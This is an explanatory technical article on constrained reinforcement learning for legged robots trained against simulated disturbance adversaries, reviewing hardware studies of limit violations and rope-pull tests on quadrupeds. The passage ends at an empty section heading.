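# Hardware tests of constrained robot policies trained against simulated adversaries

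## Constrained policies, simulated adversaries and unseen disturbances

A constrained robot policy is a learned controller that performs a task, such as walking or flying to a target, while staying within stated limits, such as avoiding falls and collisions and keeping the torque at each joint within what the motor can bear. Engineers mostly train these policies in simulation because a real robot learning by trial and error tends to damage itself. Some also train an adversary, a second learned policy that tries to make the simulated robot fail by pushing it, subjecting it to wind or changing its physics. They hope that a policy that withstands the adversary in simulation will also keep a real robot within its limits under kicks, gusts and slippery floors that were absent from training, but only hardware tests can show whether it does.

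The robot's controller, or "policy", is trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the policy reads the robot's state (joint angles, speeds, tilt) and chooses an action. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that is high when the robot does what its engineers want, such as moving at the commanded speed. A training algorithm adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected total reward over a run. After training, the engineers copy the policy onto the real robot. If they don't train it further there, this is called zero-shot transfer.

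### Limits on average and limits at every step

Reward for speed gives a policy no reason to respect a limit that slows the robot down. The standard remedy is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost beside the reward, say 1 for every time step in which a joint exceeds its torque limit and 0 otherwise. The task is then to find the policy with the highest expected reward $J_R$ among those whose expected total cost $J_C$ stays within a budget $d$:

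$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Many algorithms handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as a price on cost. The policy trains on the combined score $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and the price moves as training goes on. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, gives the usual update, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

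With a budget of 5, a cost of 8 and a step size of 0.01, each iteration adds 0.03 to the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget and falls once the cost drops below it, but it never goes below zero.

The Lagrange multiplier lags behind the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare its update to the integral part of a classical feedback controller, which responds to accumulated past error. The multiplier overshoots and oscillates, and the policy violates its constraint during training. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a multiplier that starts too small permits violations during learning, and one that starts too large slows learning. These violations do no damage in a simulator. For hardware, the more serious problem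 is that the budget is an average.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can exceed a limit at particular steps and still keep the cost of the whole run under the threshold. Averaging over many runs hides bad runs in the same way. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), one risk-sensitive method had a mean safety cost of about 1 per run during training. Its 90% quantile was zero, so at least nine runs in ten incurred no safety cost, but its 99% quantile was 39.

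Some researchers bound a probability instead of a summed cost. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-legged robot called Bolt under limits on joint torque and other quantities, and required the probability of exceeding each limit to stay below a small number. A probability is easier to interpret than a summed cost, but it is still a frequency, and the constraint allows some violations by design.

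For falls and collisions, engineers usually want a stricter requirement, that the robot never enter a set of states called the failure set. For four-legged robots, *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) counts any contact between the ground and a part other than a foot as failure. The set can be described by a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative inside it and positive outside, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The requirement is then $g(x_t) \ge 0$ at every time step $t$. A constrained problem takes this form if each violation counts as 1 and the total allowed is zero from every starting state, because a single violation would then exceed the limit. The stricter form has one constraint per state instead of one overall, so Zhang and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state.

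### Safety against every disturbance up to a bound

So far nothing has pushed the robot. Let the next state depend on the robot's action $u$ and also on a disturbance $d$ that the robot does not control: $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$. (This $d$ has nothing to do with the budget above.) The disturbance can be any member of a set $D$, for instance all forces of up to 50 N on the torso. The edge of that set is the training bound, the largest disturbance that the simulator could apply. Robust safety then has a max-min form:

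$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ \min_{t}\ g(x_t)$$

From right to left, the last minimum selects the moment in the run when the robot comes closest to failure. The middle minimum selects the disturbance policy $\mu$ that makes this closest approach as bad as possible. The maximum selects the robot policy $\pi$ that does best against that worst case. If $V(x)$ is zero or more, some policy can keep the robot out of the failure set from state $x$ under any disturbance within the bound.

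Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) stress in *ISAACS* that a single policy has to withstand all disturbances. If the disturbance were chosen before the policy, the robot could use a different policy for each disturbance, as if it knew in advance which push was coming.

*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines $V^{\pi}(x)$, the margin that a given policy $\pi$ can guarantee in the worst case, alongside the best value that any policy could reach. States where this best value is zero or more form the maximal robust invariant set. Outside it, a worst-case disturbance will lead to a violation under every policy, even if the robot looks safe at the moment. The set of states that a given policy can keep safe is the same size or smaller. A robot can therefore fail a test because its policy is worse than it could have been, or because it was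 in a state that no policy could have rescued.

None of this applies beyond the bound. Nguyen and colleagues treat the bound as part of the robot's operational design domain, the stated range of conditions under which it must work safely. A 60 N pull on a robot with a 50 N bound tests a condition that the max-min problem doesn't cover.

### A robot braking toward a wall

For example, suppose a 20 kg robot rolls along a straight track toward a wall at 1 m/s while a constant force pushes it toward the wall. The robot can brake with a force of 80 N, so the net braking force is 80 N minus the push. Its kinetic energy is 10 J, so its stopping distance is 10 J divided by that net force. Its policy was trained against pushes of up to 50 N and learned to brake fully once the wall is 0.4 m away.

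| Push toward the wall | Net braking force | Stopping distance | Result with the 0.4 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 80 N | 0.125 m | Stops with 0.275 m to spare |
| 50 N | 30 N | 0.33 m | Stops with 0.07 m to spare |
| 55 N | 25 N | 0.4 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 70 N | 10 N | 1 m | Hits the wall at 0.77 m/s |
| 80 N | 0 N | Never stops | Hits the wall at 1 m/s |

A 55 N push exceeds the training bound, but the robot still stops because the policy learned slightly more caution than it needed. At 70 N the robot crashes because the policy brakes too late; one that started braking 1 m out would have stayed within the limit. At 80 N no controller can stop the robot, so a crash there is not evidence of how well the policy generalizes.

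Whether any policy can withstand a given push also depends on the starting state. If the robot starts 0.5 m from the wall at 1 m/s, no policy can withstand a 70 N push either, because that state lies outside the maximal robust invariant set for 70 N. To interpret a failure above the training bound, one therefore also needs to know whether any policy could have succeeded from the same starting state.

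No simple formula shows whether a real robot could have stayed within a safety limit. For a simulated car with only five state variables, Hsu and colleagues computed the optimal safety policy numerically on a grid of about 91 million cells and used it as an oracle. Under the oracle's worst-case disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states from which the optimal policy stayed safe, so those failures were due to the learned controller. But such grid methods only work up to five or six state variables, and the quadruped model of Nguyen and colleagues has 36. For a walking robot, the best available substitute is probably to test a second controller on the same machine. If it survives the same push from the same stance, the limit could have been kept. If both fall, it remains unknown whether any controller could have kept it.

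### Training with an adversary and training with random draws

Adversarial training approximates the max-min problem when it can't be solved exactly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) credits Morimoto and Doya with first bringing the idea into reinforcement learning, in 2005. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended it with a second agent that learned to apply destabilizing forces to simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers. The algorithm first freezes the adversary and updates the robot's policy for a number of iterations. It then freezes the robot's policy and updates the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the robot's. The two phases repeat until neither side improves much. Pinto and colleagues note that the adversary must keep learning because the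 robot could overfit to a fixed one.

In a later version of this recipe, Hsu and colleagues update the adversary more often than the robot and keep a leaderboard of past adversaries, from which they draw an opponent for each run. Their learned adversary was still not the worst case. In 12% of the states where the controller failed against the oracle disturbance, it stayed safe in a simulated match against the learned adversary. Beating a learned adversary therefore shows only that a policy can withstand the attacks found during that adversary's training.

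Domain randomization uses no adversary. The simulator draws physics parameters, sensor noise and pushes at random from ranges the designer sets, and the policy learns to do well across the draws. Roux and colleagues varied ground friction between 0.4 and 1.5, scaled the masses of the robot's parts by 0.8 to 1.2, delayed the motors by up to two simulation steps and added pushes that changed the robot's horizontal velocity by up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. The method does not search for the combination that most degrades performance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) connects the two methods through an adversary that plays only random actions, which turns the game back into ordinary reward maximization but produces a less robust policy.

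A policy can satisfy its constraint under random disturbances and still fail under the worst ones, as the braking robot shows. Suppose each approach to the wall comes with one steady push, drawn uniformly between 50 N away from the wall and 50 N toward it. A policy that brakes at 0.25 m can cope with any push up to 40 N, so it stops in time in nine approaches out of ten, which satisfies a budget of one collision in ten. An adversary with the same 50 N bound would make it collide on every approach, and training against that adversary would increase the margin to 0.33 m.

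The gap widens as disturbances gain more components. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the chance of a random draw coming near the worst case falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each of six force components has to fall in the worst tenth of its range, only one draw in a million meets the condition. In Hsu and colleagues' car simulation, controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones lost safety quickly as the disturbance bound grew. The controller trained against the strongest adversary lost the least safety and came close to the oracle.

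I would not conclude from this that randomization is the weaker method for hardware in general.

Roux and colleagues found that randomizing two quantities, joint friction and motor delay, was indispensable for the real Bolt. Without an accurate model of joint friction, the robot collapsed as soon as they deployed it. Pinto and colleagues reason that modeling errors act like extra forces, so an adversary that applies forces can stand in for them. This is plausible for friction, but a delay is harder to imitate with a push on the torso, and an adversary can only attack through the channels its designers give it.

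Training can also fail if the adversary is too strong, because it can always prevent the robot from doing its task, and the robot then learns nothing. Zhai and colleagues add that learning to topple an unstable machine is much easier than learning to steady it. Their example is a double pendulum balanced upright, which a disturbance on the arm easily topples.

A disturbance bound that is too large makes a policy less useful even when training succeeds. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, warn that an overly broad disturbance set includes implausible events and makes the robot too conservative. With a 79 N bound, the braking robot would need a 10 m margin, which would make it useless in most rooms.

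The adversary's target also matters. In the 2017 method the adversary attacks the reward, but attacking safety can require the opposite push. If the braking robot earns reward for forward progress, the adversary reduces that reward most by pushing the robot away from the wall, whereas causing a crash requires pushing it toward the wall. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) shows that this mismatch breaks the usual Lagrangian approach, in which one adversary attacks a weighted sum of reward and safety. Its method instead uses a large fixed penalty that applies only when the constraint fails. When a hardware study reports that a policy was trained against an adversary, that adversary may never have tried to break the limit in question.

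### Four ways a disturbance can be unseen

A disturbance is unseen if training did not contain it, and it can differ from training in size, type, timing or point of action.

The easiest way to check whether a disturbance is unseen is by its size. A 70 N push is unseen if training limited pushes to 50 N, and a payload that makes Bolt 30% heavier is outside its randomized range of 20%. A disturbance can also be unseen because it is a different type of event from those in training. Nguyen and colleagues trained their robot with forces on the torso, then also walked it over irregular terrain, which the training had left out.

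Timing covers when a disturbance starts, how long it lasts and how it changes. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) describes a quadruped that has to avoid a small drone. In training the drone kept a constant heading and speed, but in the laboratory it turned toward the robot at random moments. This disturbance is arguably new in type as well as timing, and the categories overlap. Duration can matter more than peak force. A 50 N push that lasts half a second changes the speed of a 20 kg robot by 1.25 m/s, compared with 0.25 m/s for a 100 N jerk that lasts a twentieth of a second.

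A disturbance can be unseen because of its point of action, the place on the robot where the force is applied. The simulated adversary in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) could apply up to 30 N in any direction at any point of a quadruped's torso, so a 20 N tug on a leg would be unseen even though it is below the 30 N limit. Pinto and colleagues applied forces to their hopper only at its foot. The point of action also changes a force's effect, since 30 N acting 0.3 m from the center of mass twists the body three times as hard as 30 N acting 0.1 m from it.

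A disturbance can be absent from training and still be easy to withstand. Almost any robot will survive a light tap, even on a spot not touched in training. Passing a test is informative only if the disturbance could plausibly have caused a failure, ideally because another controller failed under it.

### Four conditions for a direct test

A study bears directly on whether adversarially trained limits hold in the real world if it meets four conditions.

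1. It has a trained adversary, a learned policy that chose disturbances during training. Random pushes do not count.
2. It has an explicit constraint, either a cost with a limit or a failure set. A fall penalty inside the reward falls short of this, because enough speed can pay for it.
3. It runs on real hardware.
4. It shows that the test disturbance lay outside training, through a measurement to compare with the training bound or through a difference in kind that needs no measuring. A hard shove of unknown force may look impressive on video, but it could well have been inside the bound.

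The study by Pinto and colleagues meets the first condition but not the second or third. Roux and colleagues tested a constrained policy on hardware but did not use an adversary. Hsu and colleagues used both an adversary and a constraint, but in a simulated car. The study by Nguyen and colleagues is one of the few that meet all four conditions. They pulled walking robots with a rope and recorded forces above the 50 N limit used in training.

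## Recorded limit violations on robots trained with constraints but no adversary

Judging what a simulated adversary adds requires knowing how often a robot breaks its limits when trained with constraints but no adversary. Engineers can count these violations on real legged robots, which have sensors for the angle, speed and torque of each joint. Few engineers publish the count, and two long hardware studies from 2025 omit it.

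### How Bolt learned its limits

The two-legged robot Bolt has three motors in each leg, feet that touch the ground at a single point, and no arms for balance. Roux and colleagues limited the torque, speed and acceleration of each joint, the force at each foot and the tilt of the body. They also required the robot to keep its knees and body off the ground and, when walking, to keep exactly one foot down.

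They enforced these limits with Constraints as Terminations, a method that Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CaT*. When the simulated robot breaks a limit, it loses part of the reward it could still have earned, as if the run had ended there with some probability. At each time step the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the excess $c_i$ for every constraint $i$. If a joint applies 3.6 Nm and the limit is 3 Nm, the excess is 0.6 Nm. A joint within its limit has no excess.
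2. It divides the excess by $c_i^{\max}$, a moving average of the worst recent excess on that constraint. If that average is 1.2 Nm, the ratio is 0.5. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1.
3. It multiplies the ratio by $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that the designers allow for that constraint. With a value of 0.25, the result is 0.125.
4. It takes the largest result over all constraints as the termination probability $\delta$.
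5. It cuts the reward for this step and every later one by that fraction, here 12.5%. The simulated robot carries on from the same state, so it can still learn to recover.

In symbols:

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Ten such steps in a row would leave the robot with 26% of its remaining reward. Because the algorithm compares each excess with the worst recent one, the penalty doesn't weaken as the violations shrink. Rewards must never be negative, or the robot could gain by ending the run early.

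Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried ending the reward at any violation. The simulated robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint. They therefore let the probability of ending the reward reach 1 only for collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, the maximum probability rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

Constraints as Terminations removes a share of all future reward when the robot violates a constraint, whereas the penalty from a Lagrange multiplier does not depend on how much reward the robot could still receive. Constraints as Terminations also does not aim for a violation budget, and its termination formula does not use the maximum probability that Roux and colleagues set for each violation. Designers choose how harshly training punishes a violation, but they can only find out how often violations still occur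 by measuring them afterwards.

Multipliers also have trouble with limits that a robot should never break. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) explains that with a budget of zero the multiplier keeps rising, because the cost cannot drop below zero to bring it down. In the paper's quadruped simulations, one starting value for the multiplier led to a reward of 23.7 per episode and a higher one led to 1.7.

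### Bolt and AlienGo on real ground

On the real Bolt, Roux and colleagues commanded speeds between −1 and 1 m/s along each axis, with at least three runs per speed. They calculated the force on the feet from the joint measurements, and it averaged 90% of the robot's weight at every speed. They conclude that the limit on foot force held in practice. The mean is weak evidence for that, because the force can far exceed the limit for a few milliseconds without changing the mean much. They publish no violation rates for torque, joint speed or posture.

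They also pushed the robot more than 300 times with a stick that measured the force, pushing harder in each direction until it fell. For each direction they recorded the largest impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) that Bolt survived. This comes close to measuring the impulse at which the robot violates one constraint, the ban on its body touching the ground.

Dividing an impulse by the robot's mass gives a change in speed, which can be compared with the random pushes used in training. Those pushes of up to 0.5 m/s along each axis correspond to 5.1% of the robot's weight acting for one second. Roux and colleagues illustrate Bolt's robustness with an impulse of 4% of its weight for one second, or 0.39 m/s, which is within the training range.

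In a separate demonstration, someone pulled the carpet out from under the walking robot, and it regained its balance. Training had varied the friction and unevenness of the ground but had never moved it, so the robot had not trained on this kind of slip. The evidence is one filmed recovery, with no record of torque or joint speed.

*Learning Accurate and Robust Velocity Tracking for Quadrupedal Robots* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes its method as constrained reinforcement learning, but its two "constraints" are fixed-weight penalties on asymmetric and jerky actions. Neither has a threshold, so the robot, a Unitree AlienGo quadruped, had no stated limit to violate.

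The real AlienGo followed commanded speeds to within 0.084 m/s and walked 3.1 km over asphalt, gravel, grass and slopes without human intervention. A policy trained without the two penalties and with a simple motor model failed three times in the speed tests. Another policy, trained with a better motor model but also without the penalties, never failed. The better motor model therefore explains why the failures stopped, though the penalties did make the robot move more smoothly and follow commanded speeds more accurately. Zhu and colleagues do not report pushing the real robot or logging its torque or joint speed.

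### Joint limits logged on ANYmal and Raibo

Older studies come closer to providing a baseline. In *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020) counted violations in simulation and on a real ANYmal, a 33 kg quadruped. They trained the policy by alternating between imitation of a conventional trotting controller and constrained reinforcement learning. The limits were 15 rad/s for joint speed and 300 rad/s² for joint acceleration. The hardware log covers five minutes at 400 readings a second, or 120,000 time steps.

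Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) recorded a longer hardware log for *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, covering about 25 minutes with the robot Raibo on a hiking route and a campus route. They trained controllers for seven legged robots under 11 constraints each and ran two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, on real ground. Some constraints limit an average, such as how fast a foot slides while it touches the ground. Those on joint angle, speed and torque limit a probability, so at most 2.5% of joint readings may lie outside the permitted range. Training enforces this limit with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches it.

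| Robot | Limited quantity | Violations in simulation | Violations on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Joint speed | 0.00119% | 0.0196% |
| ANYmal | Joint acceleration | 0.00178% | 0.0490% |
| Raibo | Joint angle | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Raibo | Joint speed | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Raibo | Joint torque | 0.1% | 0.2% |

ANYmal exceeded its joint speed limit 16 times as often on hardware as in simulation, and its acceleration limit 28 times as often. Both hardware rates were still very low. If the reported percentages count time steps, the joints were too fast in about 24 of 120,000 steps. In simulation, a policy trained without constraints exceeded the speed limit 1.17% of the time and the acceleration limit 1.25% of the time. Gangapurwala and colleagues did not log that policy on hardware, and they note that retuning its reward could change its behavior considerably.

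Sensors missing from the simulation also added about 10% to the real ANYmal's mass. This was a mild test of an unfamiliar load, because training had varied the mass of each part by up to 7% and gravity by up to 5%, which made the heaviest simulated robots weigh about 12% more than normal.

Raibo kept within its angle and speed limits better in reality than in simulation, but kept within its torque limits less well. The comparison is loose because the simulated figures appear to describe the policy at the end of reinforcement learning, on artificial terrain of rising difficulty, while the real robot ran a second network trained to imitate that policy using only the robot's own sensors. On hardware, Kim and colleagues checked only what the joint sensors measure directly. They give no figures for the constraints against body contact with the ground and excessive tilt, which matter most for falls.

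Lee and colleagues tested a version of ANYmal with wheels on its legs. They limited motor speed to 6 rad/s and torque to 75 Nm, below the roughly 8 rad/s and 100 Nm the motors can bear, so a violation did not endanger the hardware. The robot drove over a 20 cm block at 1 m/s with each of two policies, one trained under these constraints and a conventional one whose reward penalized violations.

The constrained policy slowed down before the drop. Its joint speed exceeded the limit in two short peaks, but its torque stayed within the limit. The conventional policy sped up and violated the limits much more. When the robots walked sideways at the highest speed used in training, the constrained policy again broke the joint speed limit less than the conventional one. Lee and colleagues plot these results but do not report violation counts or the number of runs. Their precise figures come from a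 simulated ANYmal on flat ground, where the best constrained method cut violations from 533 per episode to 0.49.

### Torque on Solo-12

The most detailed violation rates measured on hardware come from Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not exceed 3 Nm. Chane-Sane and colleagues used it to test Constraints as Terminations on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. They trained four policies from different random starting points and ran each ten times per obstacle, for 160 attempts in all. They measured the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

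| Obstacle | Successful attempts | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, from the front | 100% | 0.08% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% |

The Solo-12 average is 0.5%, the same as for simulated robots on flat ground. This agreement means little, because the simulated policies could not sense the terrain and had no obstacles to climb. The Solo-12 rates are also not comparable with Raibo's, which are percentages of joint readings rather than time steps. If no two of Raibo's 12 joints ever exceeded the torque limit at the same time, its 0.2% would be 2.4% of time steps.

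In the sideways attempts the robot often stayed off the stairs, which also keeps the torque low. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a second version in which following the commanded speed was a constraint. It succeeded in 85% of the sideways attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.8% of the time there and 1.7% overall. A violation rate should therefore be read alongside the success rate, since a robot that stands still will rarely exceed a torque limit.

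External cameras tracked the robot in these tests, and a computer looked up the surrounding terrain on a known map. For *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) gave the same robot an onboard depth camera. They tested two trained policies ten times each on every obstacle. The robot climbed a 40 cm step in 17 of 20 trials, leapt a 35 cm gap in 14 and crawled under a low obstacle in all 20.

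The reported violation rates come only from simulated runs in which the robot completed the course. In most settings, torque violations stayed under 4% and tilt violations under 10%. These rates exclude falls, where the violations were probably worst.

The real robot also seems to have drawn more current than its batteries could safely supply, which probably damaged them during the experiments. Nobody had modeled that limit or listed it as a constraint, so a log of the listed constraints would not have shown the overload.

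### Disturbances missing from the logs

No team reports pushing the robot in the tests that produced the hardware violation rates. Raibo and Solo-12 crossed varied ground, but neither team shows that this ground was outside the range of terrain in its simulator.

Gangapurwala and colleagues applied forces of 50 to 120 N to a simulated ANYmal, which withstood up to 100 N for one second. They also mention testing the real robot's response, but don't give the forces. In one test well beyond its training conditions, they randomly delayed the real robot's commands by up to 17.5 ms. Training had varied the length of a control step between 2.25 and 2.75 ms. The robot followed a command of 0.5 m/s for ten seconds with a typical error of 0.17 m/s, but became unstable when the maximum delay exceeded 20 ms. They report the speed error for this test but not whether the robot stayed within its joint limits.

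The delay test on ANYmal and the carpet test on Bolt meet three of the four conditions for a direct test: an explicit constraint, real hardware and a disturbance not seen in training. Both lack the fourth, a trained adversary, and neither has a reported violation rate. The tests on Raibo, the wheeled ANYmal and Solo-12 meet only the constraint and hardware conditions, and the AlienGo study meets only the hardware condition.

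Even if someone had pushed the robots during logging, the average over the whole log would barely have changed. A half-second push that kept a joint above its limit throughout would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the share of time in violation in a five-minute log. Raibo's 2.5% limit on the average is looser still, since all its joints could be out of range together for 37 seconds in 25 minutes without exceeding it.

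A rate also doesn't show how far the robot exceeded the limit. Lee and colleagues compared several cost functions in simulation. A cost of 1 for any violation led to 0.53 violations per episode, with an average excess of 1.02. A cost that grew with the square of the excess led to 2.77 violations per episode, but their average excess was only 0.64. A motor might well survive several slight overloads better than one large one.

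Training against an adversary could reduce violations only slightly in ordinary walking, since most of the violation rates on real robots are already below 1%. Any benefit would have to appear just after a disturbance. Measuring it would require recording the force of each push and the peak torque and joint speed in the second or so that follows, for two policies that differ only in whether they trained against an adversary.

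## Quadrupeds pulled with a measured force

Engineers can use a rope and a force gauge to pull a real robot harder than its simulated adversary could and record by how much. Nguyen and colleagues did this with two quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2. In simulation, their adversary pushed on each robot's torso with up to 50 N. The only constraint was that the robot must not fall, so their tests give no violation rates for joint torque or speed like those from the tests on ANYmal, Raibo and Solo-12.

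The robot used a simple handwritten walking controller and a separate safety filter instead of a single policy trained to walk and stay upright. When the filter predicts a fall, it overrides the walking controller with a fallback policy, which ignores the task and acts only to keep the robot safe. The adversary therefore shaped the fallback policy and the filter but not the walking controller.

Earlier safety filters for legged robots relied on simplified models that are accurate only near a steady gait, and a hard pull can take the robot far from that gait. The new filter simulates the whole robot, including the position and motion of the torso and the angle and speed of all 12 joints.

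### A margin for falling and a stance to reach

The simulator judges how close the robot is to a fall from twelve points on its body, the eight corners of a box around the torso and the four knees. The failure margin is

$$g(x) = \min\{\text{lowest corner} - 0.1\ \text{m},\ \ \text{lowest knee} - 0.05\ \text{m}\}$$

If the lowest corner is 25 cm above the ground and the lowest knee 12 cm, the margin is 7 cm. A simulated robot counts as fallen slightly before it hits the ground.

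A robot can be upright at the end of a short simulation and already be toppling. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also require it to reach a target set, a group of states in which a simple controller can hold it indefinitely. Their target is a low, almost motionless stance. The torso corners must be no higher than 40 cm and the feet within 5 cm of the ground. The torso must move at less than 0.2 m/s along each axis and turn at less than 10° per second about each axis. A second margin, $\ell(x)$, is zero or more inside this set. The outcome of a run of $H$ steps is then

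$$J = \max_{\tau \le H}\ \min\Big\{\ell(x_\tau),\ \min_{s \le \tau} g(x_s)\Big\}$$

For each moment $\tau$, the formula takes the smaller of the target margin then and the lowest failure margin up to then. It keeps the largest of these values over all moments. The result is zero or more only if the robot reaches the stance without falling first.

In simulation, the target made the filter much less sensitive to the length of its lookahead. With the target, no run ended in a fall even with a lookahead of only ten steps, although the filter intervened more often. When the lookahead was short, a filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter, because it missed falls just beyond the end of the lookahead.

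### Joint training against a 50 N adversary

At every time step the adversary chose a force of up to 50 N, in any direction, and the point where it acted. Nguyen and colleagues describe the point as anywhere on the torso, but the coordinates they list confine it to a box 20 cm long, 20 cm wide and 5 cm high. Apart from these forces, the simulator used the manufacturer's model of the robot on flat ground.

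The training method extends ISAACS, which Hsu and colleagues had tested on a simulated car, by adding the target set. It trains three neural networks together:

1. The fallback policy and the adversary play against each other in a physics simulator. The algorithm stores every step along with the resulting failure and target margins.
2. A critic learns to estimate the outcome of a run from the current state, the robot's action and the adversary's force.
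3. The algorithm adjusts the fallback policy toward actions that the critic rates higher, and the adversary toward forces that it rates lower.

Leaving aside a discount on the future, the critic approximates the solution of this equation:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}$$

The value of a state is the larger of its current target margin and the value of the next state, assuming the best action and the worst force in reply. If that exceeds the state's failure margin, the value is the failure margin instead.

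Nguyen and colleagues also tried a conventional reward of +1 in the target set, −1 for a fall and 0 everywhere else. Policies trained this way needed more simulated runs before they learned anything useful. On the real S40, they overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone pulled the rope, and so did an ISAACS policy trained without the target set. Some of these failed policies had trained against an adversary, so adversarial training alone was not enough to make a policy work on hardware.

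Hsu and colleagues had earlier shown a quadruped running an ISAACS policy as it was tugged with a rope and kicked, but they described the demonstration as work in progress and gave no numbers.

### A simulated match during every check

On the real robot, the filter uses the adversary a second time. About 3.5 times a second, the robot sends its state over a wireless link to a nearby computer, which runs the following check:

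1. It starts a simulation from the robot's current state and lets the walking controller act for the first few steps.
2. It then switches the simulated robot to the fallback policy for the rest of the run, which covers up to three seconds. The learned adversary attacks throughout.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the target stance without falling, the walking controller stays in charge of the real one. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over until a later check succeeds.

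Once the robot is in the target stance, the simple controller takes over from the fallback policy and holds the pose. Nguyen and colleagues call the whole system a gameplay filter because each decision depends on an imagined game.

A simulated fall proves, as far as the simulator is accurate, that some force within the bound would make the robot fall if the walking controller carried on. A simulated success proves much less, because a better adversary might have made the robot fall from the same state.

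Hsu and colleagues had avoided this weakness in their car simulation by checking every disturbance within the bound at once. Their filter had no violations, even against the oracle's worst-case disturbance. But it intervened about five times as often as an optimal filter would have, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who gave up the guarantee to let the robot move more freely.

### Rope pulls on the Spirit S40

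For the hardware test, Nguyen and colleagues attached a rope to the S40's torso and pulled it by hand while the robot walked toward a goal. A dynamometer on the rope measured the force 1,000 times a second and gave warnings at 40 N and 50 N. They counted two pulls as separate tugs if at least a second passed between them.

The experiment included ten runs with each of three controllers: the gameplay filter, a value-based filter and the walking controller alone. The value-based filter runs no simulation and intervenes when the critic's estimate falls below a threshold. Each controller also crossed a course of uneven ground ten times.

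| Controller | Runs without a fall, rope | Tugs withstood, up to 55 N | Tugs withstood, above 55 N | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 33 of 35 | 20 of 21 | 10 of 10 |
| Value-based filter | 4 of 10 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 13 | 5 of 10 |
| Walking controller alone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 10 |

The figures for forces above 55 N were calculated by subtraction from the published totals. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold at 55 N rather than 50 N to allow for a 10% error.

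Ten runs are too few to distinguish seven successes from four with any confidence, and Nguyen and colleagues call the comparison rough because they could not reproduce identical conditions. The results per tug are somewhat clearer. The robot fell on 5% of tugs with the gameplay filter, 21% with the value-based filter and 63% with the walking controller alone. The gameplay filter took no longer to reach the goal than the value-based filter, though it overrode the walking controller in 17% of time steps and the value-based filter did so in 10%.

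The trials hardly tested whether the gameplay filter is reliable up to its training bound of 50 N, because nearly every run exceeded that force. All three failed runs had peak forces above the bound, the lowest being 52.7 N. The peaks of the seven safe runs averaged 67.5 N and none exceeded 70.5 N, so at most one of those runs can have stayed within the bound.

Each peak is also the hardest tug in a whole run, which may not be the tug that toppled the robot. Two of the three falls followed tugs of no more than 55 N, and either of those tugs could have been below 50 N if an earlier one in the same run was harder.

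The gameplay filter did no worse above the 55 N bound than below it, and the other two controllers withstood a larger share of the tugs above it. A harder pull can't be easier to survive. One likely reason for the result is that a falling robot gives way to the rope, so the force stops rising, while a robot that resists lets the person build up a higher peak. Peak force would then depend partly on whether the robot fell, which makes it a poor measure of the tug's severity. The effect of a tug probably also depends on its direction and on which feet are on the ground at the time.

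### Peak force, duration and point of action

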